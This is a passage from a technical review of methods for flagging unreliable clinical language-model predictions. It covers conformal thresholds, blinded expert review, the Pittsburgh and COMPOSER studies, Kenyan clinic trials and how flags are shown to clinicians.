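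Average accuracy can meet a target even when accuracy for some diagnoses falls below it. The 138,949 retained reports covered only 132 of the 312 site codes. In *Automatic information extraction from childhood cancer pathology reports*, a confidence threshold of 0.9 withheld 14.8% of cases and gave high overall accuracy, but predictions for a few codes, including Kaposi sarcoma, remained inaccurate.

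### Conformal thresholds

Conformal methods limit how often a detector flags ordinary cases, without assuming that scores follow a bell curve or any other shape. The analyst scores $n$ fresh calibration reports and compares each new report with them:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration scores at least as high}}{n+1}$$

Suppose there are 999 calibration reports and nine score at least as high as the new one. Then $p$ is 10/1,000, or 0.01. A detector that flags reports with $p$ of 0.05 or less would flag the new one.

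If the new report comes from the same population as the calibration reports, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 5% chance of landing in the top 50. The number of calibration reports, $n$, limits how strict the rule can be, because $p$ can't go below $1/(n+1)$. With 18 calibration reports, the smallest possible $p$ is 0.053, so the 5% rule would never flag anything.

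The 5% limit is an average over many possible calibration sets, and a hospital has only one. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, warn that an unlucky set can keep the false-alarm rate too high for all later cases. With 999 calibration reports, the real rate will usually be between about 3.7% and 6.4%, and with 99, between about 2% and 10%. Bates and colleagues offer adjusted p-values that keep the rate within the limit for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, but the adjustment can make the detector miss more outliers.

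Calibration sets taken from a hospital archive will also include some odd reports. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) shows that these usually make the rule too cautious about flagging. If 5% of the calibration reports are odd and have the highest scores, a new report must score about as high as they do to be flagged, so ordinary reports almost never are. If the odd reports score lower than the ordinary ones, the rule produces too many false flags.

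In conformal methods, a "false flag" is a flag on any case from the same population as the calibration set, whether or not the prediction is right. Suppose all 10,000 reports in the earlier example come from that population. A 5% rule flags about 500 of them, and all 500 are false flags in this sense, even though 120 of them are on wrong predictions. A random score would meet the same guarantee but flag only about 20 wrong predictions. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover how many errors the detector finds.

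Calibrating only on reports the classifier got right brings the guarantee closer to what a clinician wants, because the guarantee then limits the share of correct predictions that are flagged. In the example, that share was 380 out of 9,600, or 4%. The guarantee still doesn't cover how many wrong predictions will be flagged.

A department that scores thousands of reports may care more about the share of its flags that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits this share on average. It sorts the $m$ reports from smallest to largest $p$, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th $p$ is at most $k\alpha/m$, and flags the first $k$ reports. With 10,000 reports and a limit $\alpha$ of 10%, the procedure flags 500 reports only if the 500th $p$ is 0.005 or less.

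*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that conformal values aren't independent, because they all depend on the same calibration set. Using this procedure with them therefore needs some justification. Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure still works on average. It too counts a flag as false when the report comes from the ordinary population, so it is better suited to finding foreign reports than errors.

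### When mistakes have different costs

A missed error usually does more harm than an unnecessary review. Guha Roy and colleagues gave every wrong diagnosis a penalty of 1, including any diagnosis of a rare condition as a common one. Declining to diagnose a common condition carried a penalty of 0.5, and a correct decision carried none. A dermatologist checked these penalties, though the team describe them as rough approximations. The total penalty was lowest at a threshold that caught 92% of the rare conditions.

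That threshold suits the test set better than it would suit a real clinic. Rare conditions made up 44% of the test cases but only about 20% of the original collection. With fewer rare cases to catch and more common ones that could be flagged needlessly, the best threshold would probably flag cases less readily.

The same calculation works for the 10,000 reports. It assigns a loss of 1 to each review and 20 to each missed error, and assumes that reviewers correct every error they see. The error counts beyond the first 500 flags are made up.

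| Reports flagged | Errors found | Cost of reviews | Cost of missed errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 500 | 120 | 500 | 5,600 | 6,100 |
| 1,000 | 160 | 1,000 | 4,800 | 5,800 |
| 1,500 | 180 | 1,500 | 4,400 | 5,900 |

Of the options in the table, flagging 1,000 reports costs the least. Flagging more reports is worthwhile as long as the error rate among the next ones flagged is above 1 in 20. The second 500 flags are worth reading because they contain 40 errors (8%), but the third 500 are not, since they contain 20 (4%).

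Some errors should also be given more weight than others. Reading a Gleason grade of 5 as 3, for example, could change a patient's treatment more than reading 4 as 3. To check this kind of difference, the dermatology team grouped rare conditions by the harm they could do if untreated. Their best detector had an AUROC of 0.892 for high-risk conditions, 0.814 for medium-risk ones and 0.833 for low-risk ones, although the high-risk group had only 64 cases.

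### Refitting after a change

A model update makes the old detector useless, even if the new model is just as accurate. Fine-tuning a model again can move every class centre and change what each of the 768 numbers represents, so distances from the old centres are no longer meaningful. The analyst has to recalculate the centres, the covariance matrix and the threshold. The analyst also has to reset any confidence thresholds, because two models with the same accuracy can give quite different probabilities.

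Changes in the records are harder to notice. Zadorozhny and colleagues list several causes, including new patient populations, treatment protocols and ways of collecting data. They also cite evidence that a model's performance can drop sharply on data only a couple of years newer. The steady results on the registry reports from after 2017 show that this doesn't always happen.

The flag rate is an easy first check. A hospital that receives 2,000 reports a week and flags 5% should expect about 100 flags a week. Chance alone will rarely move that number by more than 20, so a jump to 160 probably means something has changed.

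Combining the conformal values of a week's reports into one test can raise too many false alarms, although it looks more sensitive. Bates and colleagues showed that this happens with Fisher's method, a standard way to combine such values, when all the values share one calibration set. With three times as many new reports as calibration reports, a test designed for a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of 20.5%.

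Neither check shows whether the predictions have got worse. A harmless new template can trigger both, while a change in how pathologists assign grades could cause errors without affecting the scores. The hospital therefore needs to regularly review a random sample of recent predictions, whatever the flag rate.

If the error rate hasn't changed, the analyst can add the new reports to the reference set and reset the threshold. If it has risen, the analyst needs to work on the classifier first. Refitting only the detector would make the new reports look typical, so the detector would stop flagging them while the classifier continued to make errors.

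## Expert review of flagged cases

To calculate an error rate, someone has to decide which predictions are wrong. In a retrospective review, clinicians do this for past cases, without the time pressure of working on a ward. The San Francisco urologist's reading of the prostate outliers was a limited version of this, because only one person judged the reports and Hsu and colleagues don't mention mixing in ordinary reports for comparison. A hospital needs a stricter design to find out whether its flagged predictions are wrong more often than the rest.

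### Controls and blinding

If reviewers find 24 wrong predictions among 100 flagged reports but would also have found 20 among 100 unflagged ones, the flag is almost useless. The review therefore needs unflagged controls that resemble the flagged reports in features such as predicted grade. Without this matching, if most flagged reports have a predicted grade of 5, a high error rate may only mean that grade-5 reports are difficult. Reviewers also need a separate random sample of unflagged reports to estimate how many errors the detector misses.

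Reviewers can concentrate on the more suspicious unflagged cases if the analyst then corrects the error rate for the uneven sampling. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, studied a language model that checks medical statements against heart-disease guidelines. From a sample of 300 statements that the checker had accepted, a doctor reviewed all 11 that a second model disputed and 89 of the other 289. Three of the 11 disputed statements were wrong, as were two of the 89 others. Pooling these results gives an error rate of 5%, but this gives too much weight to the disputed statements, which made up 11% of the review and less than 4% of the sample. Weighting the two groups by their shares of the sample gives 3.2%.

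Reviewers also shouldn't know which reports have flags. People look harder where they expect a fault, so reviewers who can see the flags could find more errors among flagged reports even if the detector had picked them at random. *One note in three* (2026), which counted errors in notes that AI scribes drafted for doctors, used a blinded review to check its findings. Clinicians received a mixture of errors that automatic checks had confirmed and suspected errors that the checks had rejected. They upheld 32 of the 33 confirmed errors and agreed with all 13 rejections, although one of the study's own authors did most of the reviewing.

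Blinding doesn't make reviewers better at noticing errors. *One note in three* cites a company's preprint in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. Some of the automated reviewer's extra findings could be false alarms, since fewer than half of the statements that Masimov's checker rejected were wrong. Still, a hospital should assume that its reviewers miss some errors. If they miss the same share in flagged and unflagged reports, which is more likely when they are blinded, the error counts will be too low but the ratio between the two groups will be about right.

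### Questions and disagreements

Fixed questions make it possible to compare answers between reports and between reviewers. For the prostate classifier, four would be enough:

1. What is the correct grade according to the full report, or is it impossible to tell?
2. How hard was that to decide?
3. Is the model's prediction right?
4. If it is wrong, could the error affect the patient's care?

Reviewers should answer the first two questions before they see the prediction, so that it can't influence their answers. In *PatientFlowSynth* (2026), a test of AI agents that read patient charts, two clinicians labelled 24 cases before they saw the expected answers or the model's answers.

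The fourth question is whether an error is trivial or dangerous. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), an oncologist reviewed 78 answers that an automatic grader had marked as wrong. The oncologist found that 15 were correct, 15 had clinically insignificant errors and 48 had clinically significant errors.

A second reviewer shows how far a judgement depends on who makes it. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

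$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two reviewers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each reviewer calls 55% of cases useful, chance agreement is $0.55^2 + 0.45^2 = 0.505$. Actual agreement on 73% of cases then gives a kappa of 0.45, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The hospital also has to decide in advance what to do when reviewers disagree. In *MamaReason* (2026), two clinicians reviewed 35 cases of a medical language model's reasoning. Both reported one particular problem in 7 cases, and at least one of them reported it in 20. The problem therefore affects 20% of the cases or 57%, depending on the rule, and anyone who chooses the rule after seeing the answers can choose the result. (The clinicians could also see an automatic verdict on each case, so even their agreement may not be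 fully independent.)

### Unusual treatment decisions in Pittsburgh

Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh have run several expert reviews of clinical outliers. Their outliers were doctors' treatment decisions, not representations inside a language model. The main study is *Conditional Outlier Detection for Clinical Alerting*, by Hauskrecht, Valko and colleagues. The project's page, *Outlier-based clinical monitoring and alerting*, lists it as a paper from the American Medical Informatics Association's symposium in November 2010, though a copy appeared on arXiv in 2026.

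The team used the records of 4,486 heart surgery patients. They split each hospital stay at 8 a.m. every day and trained a separate model for each drug and laboratory test to predict whether doctors would order it. For a patient in state $x$, the anomaly score of an action $y$ was $1 - P(y \mid x)$. The alert score was the lower of two values, one based on the patient's state before the action and one on the state a day later, so an action had to remain unusual to raise an alert. For example, heparin can cause a life-threatening reaction, so doctors would normally order a particular test for a patient on the drug whose platelet count is falling. A missing order for that test would score high.

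Fifteen physicians assessed 222 alerts in groups of three, and a majority of the group found the alert useful in 121 cases (55%). The share of useful alerts rose from 19% in the lowest band of alert scores to 72% in the highest, and the score separated useful alerts from the others with an AUROC of 0.64.

*Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues, 2012) is a fuller version. It has the same 222 alerts and 121 useful ones, but the rates run from 25% to 66%. The team had changed how they calculated the probabilities, which probably moved some alerts into different bands.

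The fuller version also suggests that the rise does not simply reflect a different mix of alerts. Missing laboratory tests, the alerts reviewers liked best, made up 70 of the 99 alerts with scores of at least 0.8 but only 31 of the other 123. Yet among missing laboratory tests alone, 73% of the high-scoring alerts were useful, compared with 52% of the rest. For missing drugs the figures were 50% and 38%, though only ten of those alerts had high scores.

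Agreement between the physicians was modest. Kappas ranged from 0.32 to 0.56 in the 2010 paper and, for usefulness, from 0.18 to 0.60 in the fuller version, which lists the lowest and highest pair in each group. On average, two physicians in the same group gave the same answer about 70% of the time. All three pairs agree when the vote is unanimous, but only one pair agrees when it is two to one, so a 70% average means that a two-to-one vote decided about 45% of the alerts.

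The study had no unflagged controls, so it can't show how many useful warnings the system missed or how often reviewers would have approved an alert chosen at random. The selection also favoured high scores and patients with several alerts, so a hospital shouldn't expect 55% of all its alerts to be useful.

A smaller study from the same project had the controls. In *Identifying Deviations from Usual Medical Care using a Statistical Approach*, Visweswaran, Mezger and colleagues (2010) asked 23 physicians about 24 intensive-care patients who might have been missing a drug. The models had flagged 12 of these cases, and the physicians knew that some were flagged but not which ones. For each of six drugs, they rated four cases on whether giving the drug would be appropriate and whether an alert would be useful. Their ratings of appropriateness rose with the models' probabilities for every drug,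 with average correlations from 0.31 to 0.81. However, the three drugs with the weakest correlations produced 43 of the 53 flags in the full test data, so reviewing equal numbers of cases for each drug made the typical flag look better than it was.

*Outlier-based detection of unusual patient-management actions* (Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues, 2016) is a larger follow-up that used 24,658 intensive-care cases. Eighteen clinicians assessed 240 alerts. True alert rates ranged from 44% to 71% overall, from 31% to 61% for drugs, and from 44% to 75% for laboratory tests. The study had more than five times as many patients as the first but hardly more reviewed alerts, so its rates are not much more precise.

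The review method transfers to language models better than the numbers do. An alert in Pittsburgh was useful if a doctor might have overlooked something, whereas a flag on a prostate report is useful if the model may have misread the report. The Pittsburgh physicians also had to judge usefulness, which is partly a matter of opinion. A Gleason grade is usually written in the report, so reviewers should agree on it more often. In *PatientFlowSynth*, two clinicians who applied set rules to charts reached a kappa of 0.875. In *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), where clinicians chose among four verdicts using written criteria, two reviewers reached 0.69. The studies differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to the questions alone, but the results are consistent with the idea that specific questions improve agreement.

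In one false alert in the Pittsburgh study, the system recommended heparin for a patient who had just gone back to surgery because of bleeding. Only the progress notes mentioned the bleeding and the surgery, and the system didn't read them. Reviewers of flagged reports need the whole record, because what makes a case unusual may be outside the text the model received.

### Matching findings to actions

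Reviewers should record both whether each prediction was right and why the case is unusual, because the cause determines what to do next. The San Francisco urologist's five types of hard outlier cover several causes, but not rare diseases or clear reports that the model handled correctly.

| Finding | Action | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset's label is wrong | Correct the label | Recount the errors and look for similar labels |
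| The model received only part of the report | Restore the text and run the model again | Count how many other reports lost text |
| The report contradicts itself | Return it to its author | Run the model on the amended report |
| The report is clear but of a rare kind, and the prediction is wrong | Collect and label more such cases | Test the retrained model on new ones |
| The model keeps failing on one kind of report | Send all reports of that kind to a person | Check that none still reach the model |
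| The report is clear and the prediction is right | Change nothing | Count it as an unnecessary flag |

Reviewers should check early for wrong labels, which can make a correct model look bad. In *ClinicalBench* (2026), which tests question answering on hospital records, a physician traced 63% of the evaluator's false negatives to errors in the reference answers. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes an automated audit that marked 279 of 1,047 labels in a medical calculation test as probably wrong. A physician checked seven of them and agreed with the audit each time, but seven are too few to confirm the overall figure.

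A reviewer has to compare the model's input with the original document to tell whether the input was truncated or the report never contained the answer.

The choice between collecting more cases and restricting the model depends on how many cases exist. Hsu and colleagues first tried to include reports with grade 2 or no assignable grade, but dropped them after none of the models learned to recognise either group. There were only about 40 such reports from 18 years of operations, so waiting for more was hardly practical. A classifier restricted this way has no label for these reports, so staff would have to divert them before classification.

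Repairing flagged cases without review can introduce errors. Masimov's system automatically rewrote the statements that its checker rejected. The checker wrongly rejected 75 distinct statements, and rewriting changed 15 of them from correct to false.

Reviewers sometimes find that the problem lies in how staff keep records, in which case the model may not need to change. *Incorporating a real-time automatic alerting system based on electronic medical records* reports that recording errors caused about two-thirds of the false alarms in a hospital's system for spotting patients who were getting worse. The share of false alarms caused by these errors fell from 79% to 59% over a year.

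### One report from flag to action

The San Francisco sample report with a total score of 7 and 40% of the tumour above pattern 3 gives 3 as the primary grade in both its summary and its final diagnosis. Suppose the final diagnosis gave 4 + 3 instead.

The classifier predicts grade 4 with a confidence of 0.58, and the report is flagged because it lies between the grade-3 and grade-4 clusters. Two urologists then read it in a mixed set, without seeing the flag or the prediction. Both rate the report as hard. One writes "3" because most of the tumour is pattern 3, while the other notices that the two parts of the report are inconsistent and writes "impossible to tell".

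Under the hospital's rule, the disagreement goes to a third reviewer, who confirms the contradiction. The analyst rules out truncation by checking that the model received the whole report. The prediction had counted as correct until now because it matched the dataset label of 4, which was copied from the final diagnosis.

The reviewers can't settle the matter from the text alone, so they return the report to the pathologist. The pathologist looks at the slides again, finds that pattern 3 is the larger part, amends the diagnosis to 3 + 4 and tells the patient's doctor. The analyst changes the label to 3, counts the original prediction as wrong and runs the model on the amended report. A simple search for other reports that contain two different scores would be a sensible next step. Retraining the model wouldn't help, because the mistake was in the report.

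### Hard cases and wrong predictions

If the slides had shown more of pattern 4, the same prediction would have been right, but the flag, the urologists' answers and their difficulty ratings would not have changed. Their agreement that the report was hard therefore couldn't show whether the model had made an error. The San Francisco urologist's answers couldn't show this either, because they describe the reports and not the predictions.

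Reviewers' difficulty ratings can be almost unrelated to the model's errors. Suppose reviewers rate 40 of 100 flagged reports as hard, and the model is wrong on 10 of those and on 14 of the 60 easy ones. The error rates are 25% and 23%, so the ratings barely help identify where the model fails. A hospital that followed up only the hard reports would miss more than half of the errors.

In *PatientFlowSynth*, the two clinicians gave different labels to only 2 of the 24 cases, and both rejected the same five model answers. At least three of the model's errors were therefore on cases clear enough for the clinicians to have independently labelled them the same way.

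If a report omits the grade and the pathologist can't supply it, nobody can mark the prediction right or wrong, so the review should count it separately as unsupported. Counting such predictions as errors would make the classifier look worse at reading reports than it is, and leaving them out would hide that it gave grades with no basis in the text.

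## Using flags during patient care

A doctor who needs a Gleason grade for this afternoon's appointment has less time to resolve a difficult report than a reviewer of past cases, so a hospital that uses flags during care has to decide beforehand what staff will do in response to each one. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, argue that a medical model should be able to answer "I don't know", so that staff can consult another expert or collect more data. A radiologist interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* described software that lacked this ability: "The software will never say that it doesn't know."

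### Four uses of a flag

Suppose the prostate classifier fills in the grade on a summary page that doctors read before an appointment. The hospital could use a flag on that grade in four ways.

| Use of the flag | Who acts | How fast | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the prediction | The treating doctor reads the report | Before any decision that needs the grade | The grade stays blank |
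| Show it with a warning | The treating doctor checks it against the report | At once | A wrong grade may guide treatment |
| Send it to a second reader | A named pathologist | By a set deadline, such as one working day | The case waits in a queue |
| Log it for audit | An analyst | Weekly or monthly | The prediction stands and any fault continues |

Withholding a flagged prediction is the safest default, because an empty field can't pass on a wrong grade. It also wastes the most effort when the prediction was right, because the doctor then has to look up the grade. A warning keeps the prediction available but doesn't help if the doctor ignores it.

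Sending flagged cases to a second reader saves the treating doctor work, but the cases then wait in a queue. If the software releases the prediction when the review deadline passes, predictions will go out unchecked in busy weeks. If it holds the case indefinitely, treatment may be late. A reasonable compromise is to release the report without a grade and tell the doctor that nobody has checked it.

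The second reader can also be software. COMPOSER is a model that estimates emergency patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from vital signs, laboratory results and other structured data. In *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) added a language model that reads the patient's notes when COMPOSER's risk score falls in an uncertain range, from 0.5 to 0.75. The system then alerts a nurse only if the notes suggest a bacterial infection and severe sepsis is among the five most likely diagnoses. On 754 emergency visits, the share of alerts that were right rose from 25% to 58%, while the share of sepsis cases found stayed at 71%. An intermediate risk score, not an outlier score, triggered the second reading, which probably helped because the notes contain information that COMPOSER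 never received. A second model reading the same truncated prostate report would not have that advantage.

Logging a flag doesn't help the patient whose report was flagged, but it suits a detector that the hospital hasn't yet validated, or one that mainly picks up changes in the records. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024) combines outlier detection on medical images with the control charts that factories use to notice when a process drifts.

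A hospital can use different flags in different ways. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) built a monitor that runs several models alongside a commercial detector of brain haemorrhage. The monitor sorts the detector's results by how much confidence they deserve and suggests a different action for each group. For the prostate classifier, the software could withhold the grade when the report doesn't contain one, show a warning when the report lies between two clusters, and only log the report when it uses a new template.

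Sometimes the best person to alert is the report's author. *RadCLARE* describes a system that checks radiology reports for errors within seconds of submission and alerts the doctor with a pop-up window. A pathologist who has just typed two different Gleason scores could correct the mistake in a minute, but weeks later someone would have to get the slides out again.

### When the software withholds a prediction

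Estimates of how much it helps to withhold predictions usually assume that a doctor who gets no prediction decides as well as a doctor who has no model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. The clinicians read case descriptions of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these or none, and each condition has its own standard treatment.

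Every clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw all the model's predictions. For the other, the software withheld the wrong ones and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". These clinicians first had to tick a box confirming that a withheld prediction meant neither yes nor no. The table covers only the conditions for which the software withheld, or would have withheld, the prediction.

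| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given when not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment missed when needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding predictions eliminated the extra unnecessary treatments but did not reduce the missed ones. The 7-point gap in accuracy between no AI and withheld predictions could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction to mean that the condition was absent, despite ticking the box. Alternatively, the conditions still displayed may have come to mind more easily.

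Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used decision support in practice and by 2 among those who had. The team didn't test this difference statistically, and the two groups also differed in age, sex and profession.

The experiment favored withholding because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to hide. The software therefore withheld every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of what it withheld was right. A real detector would miss some wrong predictions, and most of those it withholds may be right. On the other hand, the cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the later decline.

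A blank is more dangerous for some items than for others. Every gradable prostate cancer has a primary grade, so a doctor who sees no grade knows that it is missing. Seminal vesicle invasion is a yes-or-no item, and a doctor could easily read a blank as "no invasion". Replacing the blank with "Not assessed, read the report" would be clearer, although the result with the tick box suggests that wording alone may not be enough.

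### When the prediction stays on display

Several small or non-clinical studies have tested showing warnings beside a model's predictions, and the results are mostly discouraging. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw images of blood cells with a model's prediction and an uncertainty score. When the prediction was wrong, they agreed with it in 12 of 30 responses. Some of the wrong predictions had high uncertainty scores and others had low ones, so this figure doesn't show how much a high score helped.

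Warnings change behaviour, but they may not improve decisions. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) reports that users of a breast cancer tool trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer over the diagnosis when it displayed low confidence. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews experiments outside medicine in which hedged wording made people accept fewer answers without making them more accurate. In another experiment it covers, people relied less on low-confidence recommendations, but their decisions didn't improve because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. Boundary reports could well have this problem, since the San Francisco urologist also found them difficult.

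Asking doctors to consider whether to trust an AI doesn't seem to be enough to improve their diagnoses. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, physicians who had to judge whether to trust an AI's list of diagnoses diagnosed correctly 41.5% of the time, against 46% for those who didn't. The study had only 20 physicians, so that difference means little. Those who judged the list had no warning or other material to base their judgement on.

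The closest test of an outlier message is the fourth experiment in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), in which 800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Two apartments had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced them far too high. Half of the participants saw a red message that pointed out the unusual combination and asked them to take it into account. Their estimates were further from the model's inflated prices than those of the other participants.

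Without the message, people who could see the model's formula followed its bad prices more closely than people who couldn't, perhaps because the extra numbers distracted them from the odd layout. With the message, this difference was no longer clear.

This result is encouraging for outlier flags, but the participants weren't experts, and most adults can tell that three bathrooms are unusual for one bedroom. The message also appeared only where the model was badly wrong, so the experiment can't show what people do after seeing several flags on sound predictions.

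### What a flag should tell the clinician

A flag is more useful when it names the unusual feature. If it reads only "outlier score 0.98", the doctor has to search several hundred words for the reason. The reason can't be read from the score, because a Mahalanobis distance combines 768 numbers, none of which corresponds to a field in the report. The software has to check separately whether the flagged text is cut off, whether it contains a Gleason score, whether it contains two different ones, and whether the template is new.

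With those checks, the flag could read, "The text the model received contains no Gleason score. The last 140 tokens were cut off. See the final diagnosis." The doctor can then check the final diagnosis in seconds.

Similar past cases can help when no field is missing. The software could display the five nearest training reports with their confirmed grades. If three have grade 3 and two have grade 4, the doctor knows that the report is borderline. If even the nearest report is very different from the new one, the software should display a warning, because the list would otherwise look like support for the prediction. The hospital would also need permission to show one patient's text in another's record.

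*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) studied how clinicians worked through cases with different kinds of AI information. Seeing what their peers had done could make clinicians more confident, and moderate risk scores helped them decide how much to prioritise gathering information. A flag could also prompt them to gather information if it suggests a next step, such as calling the pathologist.

Explanations can also reassure people too much. In the blood-cell study, an explanation of the model's uncertainty sometimes made an expert more confident in the prediction, because it matched the expert's own doubts. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found 11 in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. Relevant explanations, confidence signals and feedback on the system's performance contributed to this match. Three of those 11 studies still reported problems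 such as over-reliance, particularly when the explanation was very reassuring or time was short.

### Outlier rejection in a live sepsis model

No published study appears to have given clinicians flags during live care that were based on a clinical language model's representations. The closest system is COMPOSER, which predicts sepsis from structured records and rejects records whose representations are outliers (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021, *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*). A network turns each patient's record into a representation, and the software compares it with two stored sets, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without. If the representation conforms to neither set, the software labels the record "indeterminate" and makes no sepsis prediction.

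Across more than 6 million time windows, the model rejected about 20% of windows from patients without sepsis and 8% of windows from patients with sepsis. In the median test group, it rejected every septic window for 1.1% of the septic patients, so it could not have raised an alert for them in time.

Shashikumar and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious how a user should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low-risk one. If neither produces an alert, a nurse can't tell whether the patient is probably fine or the model had no basis for a prediction. They suggest separating indeterminate cases by risk score and by how much data is missing, so that a record with many gaps could lead to more laboratory tests. Missing data is especially worrying because it can produce a falsely low score.

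Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, studied COMPOSER in two emergency departments in San Diego. Before launch, physicians reviewed its output in real time, nurses did not see it, and the team adjusted the system. After launch, an alert appeared when a nurse opened the chart of a patient at risk. The nurse could answer that there was no suspected infection, that treatment had already started, or that they would notify the doctor immediately. The first answer silenced the alert for 8 hours, and either of the others silenced it for 12. Nurses closed about 6% of alerts without answering.

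Over five months, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital, compared with 11.4% expected from earlier trends, a reduction of 1.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5). The study compared periods before and after the launch without randomisation, and deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. It also tested the system as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the outlier step contributed.

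### Language-model advice in Kenyan clinics

Two studies from Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, show how clinicians respond to a language model's advice during real consultations, though neither tested outlier flags. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe after a three-year diploma.

In 2024, clinicians could press a button in the record system to get advice from GPT-4o. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 encounters with such advice. The physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%), and 67 of these reached the final record, 25 in full and 42 in part. Follow-up found no patients harmed as a result. In 362 encounters, clinicians kept their own risky plans despite helpful advice.

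Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice and 22% of the beneficial advice. Part of that gap may come from how the study counted. A later audit of the most serious cases found that many were omissions, such as GPT-4o endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already entered. Such a treatment stays in the record even if the clinician ignores the advice. One reviewer also accounted for 10 of the 37 recommendations rated as major safety concerns.

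An outlier score might have caught some of GPT-4o's mistakes. GPT-4o once expanded "FGC", a local abbreviation for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision", and such text might score as an outlier if the reference set contained few Kenyan notes. This is speculation, and the score might have missed much of the harmful advice, which concerned common drugs and complaints.

The second study was a randomised trial of a newer version that automatically checked clinicians' entries and displayed a green, yellow or red signal. Red meant that GPT-4o had found a critical problem in the entry. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without this version (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*).

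An expert panel reviewed 1,000 encounters with red alerts and rated the advice as at least mostly safe and appropriate in 918. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 encounters, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged the clinician's response unjustified in 716. At most 232 of those were cases where the clinician ignored the advice, so in at least 484 the clinician had followed some or all of it. A hospital that counts every partly followed alert as a success would therefore overestimate how well its alerts work.

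Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the system and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the system, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The experts rated diagnoses, notes and treatment plans better with the system.

The red alerts in Nairobi were about the clinician's own work, while an outlier flag is about the model's. Clinicians may find it easier to accept that a model is wrong than that they are, so the uptake figures may not apply to outlier flags. The figures do show that a problem can remain unsolved even after a correct and prominent alert.

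### Alert fatigue and unflagged cases

Alert fatigue occurs when alerts take so much time and mental energy that clinicians start overriding relevant ones along with the rest, as *Reducing Alert Fatigue by Sharing Low-Level Alerts With Patients* explains. Outlier flags are likely to cause it if most of them mark correct predictions.

The number of alerts seems to matter as well as the share that are correct. In San Diego, earlier work suggested that only about 20% of COMPOSER's alerts would be correct at the chosen threshold. But each nurse received an average of only 1.65 alerts a month, and nurses answered nearly all of them. Their pattern of answers stayed steady for the five months of the study.

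Experience with prescriptions supports this. MedAware, a commercial system, alerts doctors when a prescription is unusual for the patient. *Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions* describes a live study in which it checked 78,017 prescriptions and raised 282 alerts (0.4%), after which doctors stopped or changed 135 orders. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* reports that at Sheba Medical Center in Israel, MedAware produced nearly 100 times fewer alerts than the older rule-based system and led to more than eight times as many prescribing changes. These alerts concern doctors' orders, not a model's predictions, but they show that outlier alerts can be rare enough for doctors to act on them.

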